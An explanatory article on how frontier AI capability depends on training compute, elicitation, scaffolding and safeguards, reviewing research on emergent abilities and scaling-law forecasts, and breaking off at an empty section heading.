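# Why frontier AI models have no fixed capability ceiling, and what that means for regulation by threshold

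## What does it mean to say that an AI model can do something?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best known are large language models, which produce text and code and can also run as agents that use tools. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an AI model as a large number of numeric values (its parameters) in a certain arrangement (its architecture). Training sets the values of the parameters, which engineers usually call weights. After training, the weights are a file that its owner can copy, run or alter.

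What people can do with that file varies greatly with later training, the computing power available for each task, the software around the model and the restrictions on its use. Legislators have attached duties to a single number, the amount of computation used in training, and a developer settles most of that number before these other factors apply.

### One model from training to use

The largest Llama 3 model is a convenient example because its developer, Meta, published an unusually full account of how it built the model and made the weights free to download. The model dates from July 2024 and newer ones are more capable, but developers still build models in the same stages.

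*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, software first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and one token covers about four characters of English. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable. Meta repeated this over 15.6 trillion tokens, about half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and most of the rest computer code. When pretraining ends, the architecture, the vocabulary and the record of the training data are settled for practical purposes, but anyone who has the weights can change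 them through further training.

Meta did so itself in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so Meta put the model through several rounds of fine-tuning, that is, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The data included answers for the model to imitate and pairs of answers in which a person had marked the better one. At this stage Meta also trained the model to use tools, saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning, and added safety measures. Post-training changed the values of the model's weights but not their number or the model's architecture.

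Meta then released both versions, together with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. This release fixes very little about the system people end up using, because Meta cannot recall the copies, and anyone who downloads Llama 3 can leave out Llama Guard or train the model further. By contrast, developers who keep their weights on their own servers and sell access can change the weights, filters and standing instructions at any time, while their customers control only what they send and what they build around the replies.

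When a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but nearly everything else can change. Someone writes the instructions, decides how many tokens the model may generate and connects it to a search engine or a command line. The software that does this is called the scaffold, or harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, which constructs the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools, keeps track of the state of the task, and loops until the work is done. The word "model" can therefore mean several things. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) deals with this by treating one model as having many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards.

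### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is the speed of a chip, which is another quantity altogether.) For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the standard estimate is

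C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

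C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The estimate also works for older models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which popularised the idea that larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack, gives 3.14 × 10²³.

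In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only part of the network processes each token. For these models, N must count only the active parameters, as it does in the training estimates of *UberWeb* (2026), so two models of equal total size can differ widely in training compute.

A second method is to multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip, and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Each of Meta's chips sustained roughly 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 16,384 of them would need about 67 days without interruption to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for developers if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

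People disagree more about which computing to count than about how to do the multiplication. The Commission counts cumulatively, including fine-tuning before release and the computing used to produce non-public synthetic training data, even data the developer threw away. It excludes test runs and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, arguing that the known statistical laws relate performance to pretraining compute and that fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total when they wrote. Under either method, training compute measures computing already done, so a better prompt can't raise it.

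### Capability as a success rate

Most evidence about what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Meta tested its largest model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The model scored 87.3% when the prompt included five solved questions, and 88.6% when it included none but the model could write out its reasoning before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a competing model from Anthropic, scored 89.9% and 88.3% under the same conditions, so which model ranked higher depended on the form of the prompt. These differences are too small to support strong conclusions, but they show that an MMLU score is incomplete without a description of how the model was prompted.

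A usable definition has to finish it. Capability is what a system can do at a stated success rate under stated conditions, and the success rate depends on at least six things:

success rate = f(weights, added training, inference compute, scaffold, safeguards, task)

The weights are the model's parameters as the developer left them, and added training is any further training that anyone has done on them since. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the trained model on a task. A dense model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, or some 8 × 10¹¹ for the largest Llama 3 model, and the total grows as the model writes out longer reasoning. Safeguards include filters like Llama Guard and training that makes a model refuse certain requests. A claim about what a model can do covers a range of numbers unless it specifies all six conditions.

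Researchers have proposed tests, rather than a minimum success rate, for deciding when a model "can" do something. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score, over many questions and phrasings of the prompt, stays significantly above a baseline, even after small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, because a single failure may come from an ambiguous question, randomness in the model's output or a bug in the program that reads the answer. A success can also mislead if the solution was in the training data and the model merely reproduces it.

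Where to set the bar depends on what is at stake. A translation program that is right 5% of the time is useless. A program that finds a way into a computer network on 5% of its attempts is not, if its user can keep trying. Researchers express the value of repetition as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

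pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 5%, ten attempts give 40% and a hundred give more than 99%.

That arithmetic applies to one task at a time, so a benchmark average cannot stand in for p. Suppose two models each score 10% on a single attempt. Model A has a 10% chance on every task, while Model B always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Ten attempts raise A's score to 65%, but B's stays at 10% after any number of attempts. Attempts can also fail to be independent, usually because a scaffold feeds the result of one into the next, and the true success rate may then be well above the formula's. Finally, pass@k counts a task as solved even if only one answer in a hundred is correct, but the user benefits only if they can tell which one it is, for example with a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics.

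### Default, elicited and modified performance

A single model therefore has several levels of performance, and three of them matter for regulation.

Default performance is what the model does with an ordinary prompt and the developer's own settings. Elicited performance is what skilled people get from it by adjusting the prompts, tools and computing budget. Performance after modification is what the model could do if someone changed it, mainly through further training. The last two differ in degree, since testers often do a little fine-tuning themselves.

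The gap between default and elicited performance can be large for trivial reasons. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, sorts failures by how easily a tester could fix them. It calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it, for example when the scaffold cut off the task instructions, or when the model refused on ethical grounds or submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in a long task. METR places trade-offs between these two categories, where a fix that helps on one kind of task does harm on another. METR described its scheme as informed guesswork that it had not confirmed by experiment, but the scheme is still useful because it leads testers to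 ask what it would take to make the model succeed.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* makes a related distinction between latent abilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model acquires only through training. In principle, this distinction separates elicitation from modification. But a failed test looks the same in both cases, so a tester who has tried twenty prompts without success cannot tell whether the ability is absent or another prompt would have brought it out.

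Modification is the hardest level to estimate because it depends on people the developer doesn't know and on methods that may not exist yet. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of an openly released model that becomes much more dangerous over the years, with no change to the released file, as post-training and scaffolding techniques improve.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

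When a model fails a task because it refuses on ethical grounds, the refusal may not show whether it could have done the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a subject can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. The EU's code also separates the two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, as an example of a propensity that providers must examine alongside capabilities.

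The two also behave differently in measurement. More capability never hurts. Psychologists who design examinations commonly model the chance of success on a question as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where θ is the ability of the person or system, b the difficulty of the question and a the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises steadily from there. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that no such curve fits a propensity, because there can be too much of one as well as too little. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, and both get the answer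 wrong without any lack of arithmetic. The remedy is to multiply two curves, one for each end of an acceptable band from b₁ to b₂:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and the constant A scales the peak to 1. As the upper end of the band goes to infinity, the curve becomes the ordinary capability curve.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other. The propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted success better than either alone. Their example is a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but has a bias about age or sex. It produces poor assignments where the bias affects its decisions and excellent ones elsewhere. A tester who saw only the poor assignments would underrate what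 the system can do, and removing the bias would make the system more effective without teaching it anything about staffing.

### Limits without a known ceiling

A model's abilities are still limited. Given one set of weights and a finite list of combinations of tools, prompts and computing per task, at least one combination gives the highest success rate. That rate is the model's capability ceiling for the list, and it may be low. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks by a model's chance of solving them, and its lowest group contains tasks that the model has effectively no chance of answering correctly with its current weights. Repeated attempts barely help with these tasks. If the chance of success is one in a million per attempt, a thousand attempts raise it to only about 0.1 per cent. Models are also limited by how much text they can take in and by when their training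 data ends. The largest Llama 3 can take in 128,000 tokens at a time, and its training text stops at the end of 2023.

A frontier model's capability ceiling is neither fixed nor known. The conditions under which a model can be tested keep multiplying as people write new scaffolds, buy more computing power and invent new training methods, and testers can try only some of the conditions that exist today. One success shows that a model can do a task in some circumstances, but a failure is evidence only about the circumstances of that trial.

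The idea of a ceiling also makes sense only if there is some limit on how the model can be modified. Without one, a person could replace all 405 billion of Llama 3's weights with better ones, and "what Llama 3 could do" would then describe the replacement. Anyone who states a ceiling therefore has to specify how much further training and how much computing per task it assumes, which tools the model can use, and who is working with it.

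## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Developers would like to know what a bigger model will be able to do before they train it. They can predict its average performance at predicting text, which is measured by the pretraining loss. This loss falls smoothly and predictably as they add parameters and training data. The loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over a large body of text.

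Scores on particular tasks often look different. They can stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. If the underlying abilities appear just as suddenly, tests on a small model are little help in predicting what a larger one can do, and a modest increase in training compute could produce a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether the jumps are real.

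### The 2022 claim

The argument began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Jason Wei and colleagues collected results from the leading model families of the day. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability by extrapolating smaller models' scores.

One of their examples was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, at 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the same thing happened at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Another example was MMLU, the academic exam on which the largest Llama 3 later scored 87%. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than the 25% expected from guessing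 among four options, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance once its training compute reached 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' explanation was reasonable but wrong, since more scale was enough.

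Wei and colleagues correctly expected better data to lower the scale at which an ability appears, and they did not regard these numbers as properties of the abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

Wei's group also found that their own curves missed some early improvement. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they computed the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved.

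### How a score can jump while the model improves steadily

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into a general objection. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a single token right is then

p = e^(−loss)

and it rises smoothly too. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of earning the point is

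P(all right) = p^L = e^(−L × loss)

For an answer of ten tokens, a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the score from 0.1% to 35%, and a further rise to 0.98 takes it to 82%. The longer the answer, the later and steeper the climb:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | All 10 right | All 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | practically never |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% | 0.003% |
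| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.998 | 9.98 | 98% | 82% |

Small tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, but on 10,000 questions it would get about ten right.

Multiple-choice scoring produces jumps in a different way. A model earns the point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If it gives the correct option 30% and a wrong option 31%, it scores zero. Raising the first by one percentage point and lowering the second by one can earn it the full point.

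To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The models showed the familiar jump on the longer answers when an answer counted only if all of it was right. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

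"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-Bench results because most models with reported emergent abilities could not be queried. More than 92% of the reported cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share depends partly on how many tasks used those rules, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that scoring causes the jumps. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the paper rescored its multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures error using the probability the model gives each option. The jumps disappeared.

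The same group also made an ability appear to emerge suddenly by changing how they measured it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the results showed a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics is an approximation, because errors on successive tokens are not independent. Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic, since if the correct answer is 5000, it rates 9000, with one wrong digit, as closer than 4999, with four. Still, the experiments show convincingly that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability. The group claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, and explicitly left open whether language models can have such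 abilities.

### When only a complete answer counts

A smoother metric does not always measure what people care about. The computer scientist Boaz Barak made this point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, by comparing a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. Measuring the height makes the improvement look gradual, but the athlete still has to clear the hurdle.

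Barak argues that much real work is like this, especially reasoning, in which one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The last column of the table shows how strong the effect can be. For a task of 100 steps, an improvement from 98% to 99.8% per step raises the chance of finishing without an error from 13% to 82%. A program that breaks into a computer network either works or doesn't, and its user gets no partial credit for the lines of code that were correct. (The formula is too pessimistic for a system that can notice its errors and repair them, but such a task still has to be finished.)

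A jump can therefore be an effect of the metric and still matter in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation offers some hope of predicting it, because someone who could measure the success rate at each step could calculate when the whole task would become feasible. Barak doubts that this is possible in general, because people often do not know how to divide a hard task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it.

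### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each processed 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on twelve datasets, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

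Models of different sizes performed about equally well once they reached the same loss, though the smaller ones had to train for longer to get there. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A further 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, scored little better than guessing on these four.

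On MMLU and C-Eval the team also tried two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold appeared there as well. The other was the Brier score, and here the result needs some care. For a question with four options, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth:

Brier score = Σ (probability given to the option − 1 if it is correct, 0 if not)²

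A lower Brier score is better. A model that gives a wrong option 100% probability scores 2, and one that gives each of the four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. In the experiment, the Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it got no better than 0.75, which a model can score by giving equal probabilities whatever the question. The models were learning to guess with less misplaced confidence. A smoothly improving Brier score, like LaMDA's, therefore need not mean that a model is getting better at the task.

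This is good evidence that metrics do not explain everything, but "jump" is too strong a word for what the team found, because scores rose gradually after the threshold. Still, someone who had seen only the flat part of the curve would not have expected the rise. The team also tested the word problems only with all-or-nothing scoring. The figure of 2.2 depends on their data and their way of splitting text into tokens, so it cannot serve as a general warning line for other developers' models.

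Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models lack until their loss falls below a certain level. On this definition, size matters only because it helps lower the loss. Two models trained with very different amounts of compute can both reach that level if the one with less compute used it more efficiently.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide large changes in the scores behind it. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option relative to the others.

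As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then improved (a U-shaped curve), while performance on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. Among the smaller models, these trends roughly cancelled out, so the average barely changed. The average began to rise sharply at about the model size where performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time.

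One of the hard questions may help explain why a larger model can do worse. It asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. On average the small models gave this option a probability of 18%, the lowest of the four, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned no physics should show no particular preference for the hot-to-cold answer. A slightly better one may handle the physics but not the negation, and so do worse than chance. Only a still better model handles both. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest a more speculative explanation, that models of middling size overfit, meaning they become too sensitive to accidental features of their training data.

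The study covers six multiple-choice tasks, and Wu and Lo doubt that every reported case follows this pattern. They sorted the questions by how well the smaller models had done on them, so "hard" means hard for those models. The continuous score made the curve smooth on a set of questions in Persian, but even with that score, the average still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic.

Their data also show that abilities are only loosely tied to the amount of compute. Across the 56 models, MMLU scores began to rise sharply at about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Wei and colleagues had listed GPT-3 as beating chance at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times as much. Better training explains some of the difference, and the choice of model sizes may also explain some. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so an improvement anywhere in that range would have looked like a sudden jump at 175 billion.

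### The part played by chance

All these curves rest on the assumption that a second model of the same size, trained on the same data, would have scored about the same. But training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the training examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Developers usually train one model of each size, so published curves cannot show how much the seed matters.

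In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, one group of models solved most of the longer sums, another failed most of them, and few models fell in between.

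As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. If successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and a somewhat larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the average over many runs rises from 39% to 56%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see 5% followed by 90%, and report an emergent ability. With other random seeds, the same researcher could see a success at both sizes, or a success followed by a failure.

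The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, a continuous quantity, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the clusters. The team therefore rejects the idea that a better metric will always smooth out a jump. They also reject the idea that an ability becomes available at the size where people first notice it. In the addition task, a few successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or once each layer had two attention heads (described below), but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A model can therefore be large enough for an ability and still fail to acquire it through bad luck.

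Repeating the experiment with full-scale language models would cost too much, so the team used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of the last layers with random values and trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, they all scored about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture. Random guessing earns 25%, so a score near zero means that a model was not producing valid answers. Chance mostly determined whether a model learned the multiple-choice format, which is a much simpler task than learning law or physics.

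In a third experiment, which of two rules a model learned depended on chance. The team trained models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. More capacity made the models more systematic, but not always correct. With six layers, most models scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule perfectly. Models with three layers clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

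### What changes inside a model when an ability appears

None of this explains why a model should acquire a skill all at once. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found a mechanism for some simple skills. They used Pythia, a set of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They studied models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size, each with a different random seed. Every run had 154 saved copies, from the untrained model to step 143,000.

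One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The prompt was the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, so the correct next token was 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, some seeds never succeeded. Successful models learned the skill at very different points in training, though larger ones learned it earlier on average. In each case the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

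The explanation involves attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one position in the text to another. Each layer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token so far and draws most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern, which is sparse if nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens. To continue the repeated sequence, one head has to attend to the previous token and another has to attend to the material to be copied. Both heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text before the jump, but afterwards each had the pattern required for its part of the task.

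That might have been a coincidence, so Baherwani and colleagues tested it using two saved copies of a model, one from just before the jump and one from just after. They replaced the earlier copy's attention patterns with the later copy's, one head at a time, without changing its weights. When they replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together, the earlier copy performed nearly as well as the later one. It already had most of what it needed for the task but wasn't attending to the right parts of the input.

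To find out what makes a pattern hard to learn, the team built artificial tasks with known solutions. In one of them, the model reads a string of zeros and ones, and each digit of its output depends on whether a subset of the input, which the model has to discover, contains an odd or even number of ones. With 16 input digits and subsets of three, a one-layer model learned the task in a series of sudden drops in loss. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct positions, it learned smoothly and almost at once. With 32 digits, models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 training steps, except when each output depended on a single digit or on all of them.

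The number of possible subsets helps explain this. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, but about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, and only one way to choose all 32. Getting close to the right subset also helps little, since missing one position makes the answer wrong half the time. The model therefore has little to guide its search, and it progresses when it finds the right pattern. Adding attention heads sped up learning, probably because each head gives the model another chance to find the pattern. That would explain why larger models acquire such skills earlier and more reliably, and why the exact timing still depends on chance.

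These findings may not fully carry over to frontier models. The largest Pythia model in the study is about a thousand times smaller than the largest Llama 3, and the tasks are elementary: copying, repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way. They also tracked individual examples, and the jumps for different examples of the same task came at different times, so the average over a whole benchmark would rise more gradually than their curves. Most of the jumps they report occur during the training of a single model, whereas the original claim was about differences between models of different sizes.

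The study does show that abrupt change happens in real language models, on a continuous measure and for an identifiable reason. The finding may also apply to abilities other than copying. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Finding and copying earlier material is one of the basic operations of in-context learning. If a model acquires that operation suddenly, its scores on many tasks that depend on it could rise together.

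### What each side has established

The sceptics have shown that researchers need to check the underlying probabilities, and use a test large enough to detect rare successes, before inferring a sudden change in a model from a sudden change in its exact-match or multiple-choice score. Many of the examples from 2022 no longer look sudden when checked this way.

Other research has shown that some abilities do appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the metrics used explain some of the reported cases, but that researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. The survey considers it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism.

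Progress can also be smooth overall and sudden for particular skills. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize, in work that Schaeffer's and Baherwani's groups both discuss, that a language model learns a very large number of separate skills. It may learn each one abruptly, but it learns them at different times, so its average loss declines smoothly. A developer could then predict the next model's loss very accurately and still be surprised by a particular skill.

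Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "suddenly" refers to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, argues that the usual definition does not specify what is growing, which questions the model must answer, or how success is measured. Scores can jump as model size, training time or the proportion of relevant data increases, and an ability that looks sudden on one of these scales may look gradual on another.

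Neither side has found a fixed amount of training compute at which a given ability appears. Even in the original examples, LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to begin doing three-digit arithmetic.

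## Can developers predict what a larger model will be able to do?

Developers can't train a frontier model many times to find the best design, so they train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want to build. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. An accurate scaling law saves money, and it could also let a developer predict a dangerous ability in time to improve security or postpone the training.

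### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

The usual forecast has two steps. The developer begins by predicting the pretraining loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The small models supply estimates of the five constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model grew, since nothing can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D increase. For a fixed amount of compute, C ≈ 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the developer always divides the compute in this way, the loss depends on C alone:

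L = E + a/C^b, with b = αβ/(α + β)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining avoidable loss. If b were 0.15, the share would be 29%.

The developer then converts the loss into a score on a particular task, using an S-shaped curve:

score = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) × σ(k(L₀ − L))

Here s₀ is the score from guessing, s₁ is the highest score, L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between them, and k is how steeply the score rises. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used this method for Llama 3, but measured the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions instead of on general text.

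The S-shaped curve can magnify a small error in the predicted loss. Suppose k is 10 and scores run from 0 to 100%. If the predicted loss is 0.05 too high, the predicted score is about 12 points too low for a model in the middle of the curve, but less than one point too low for a model that scores 2%. Small models at the foot of the curve cause a different problem, because many curves fit their near-zero scores equally well but start to climb at very different places.

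### Errors in the loss forecast

Predicting the loss is the more dependable step, but researchers have still made serious mistakes in it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the two most influential studies contradicted each other. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase parameters much faster than data, and early language models had too little training data as a result. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

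Poor tuning of the small models is a common cause of error in these predictions. Before training, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings: 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes the small models carelessly will therefore get the slope of the curve wrong. The team warns that extrapolation compounds small errors even after thorough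 tuning.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own computer code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For this it skipped the loss and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

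−average of ln(pass rate) = α/C^k

OpenAI recorded the HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Leaving out the hardest problems matters more than the wrong prediction on the easy ones. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally. It can predict that an existing ability will become more reliable, but not whether a missing one will appear. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, its earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

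Later researchers could not predict as far ahead. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict the largest Pythia model's results on the GSM8K word problems from smaller and less trained versions. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included a version with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. Even then, the logarithm of the pass rate was off by about 10%, so a true rate of 5% could be forecast as anything from 3.7% to 6.7%. OpenAI's choice of problems and its effort to make training predictable probably helped it forecast further ahead.

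### Why task scores are hard to forecast

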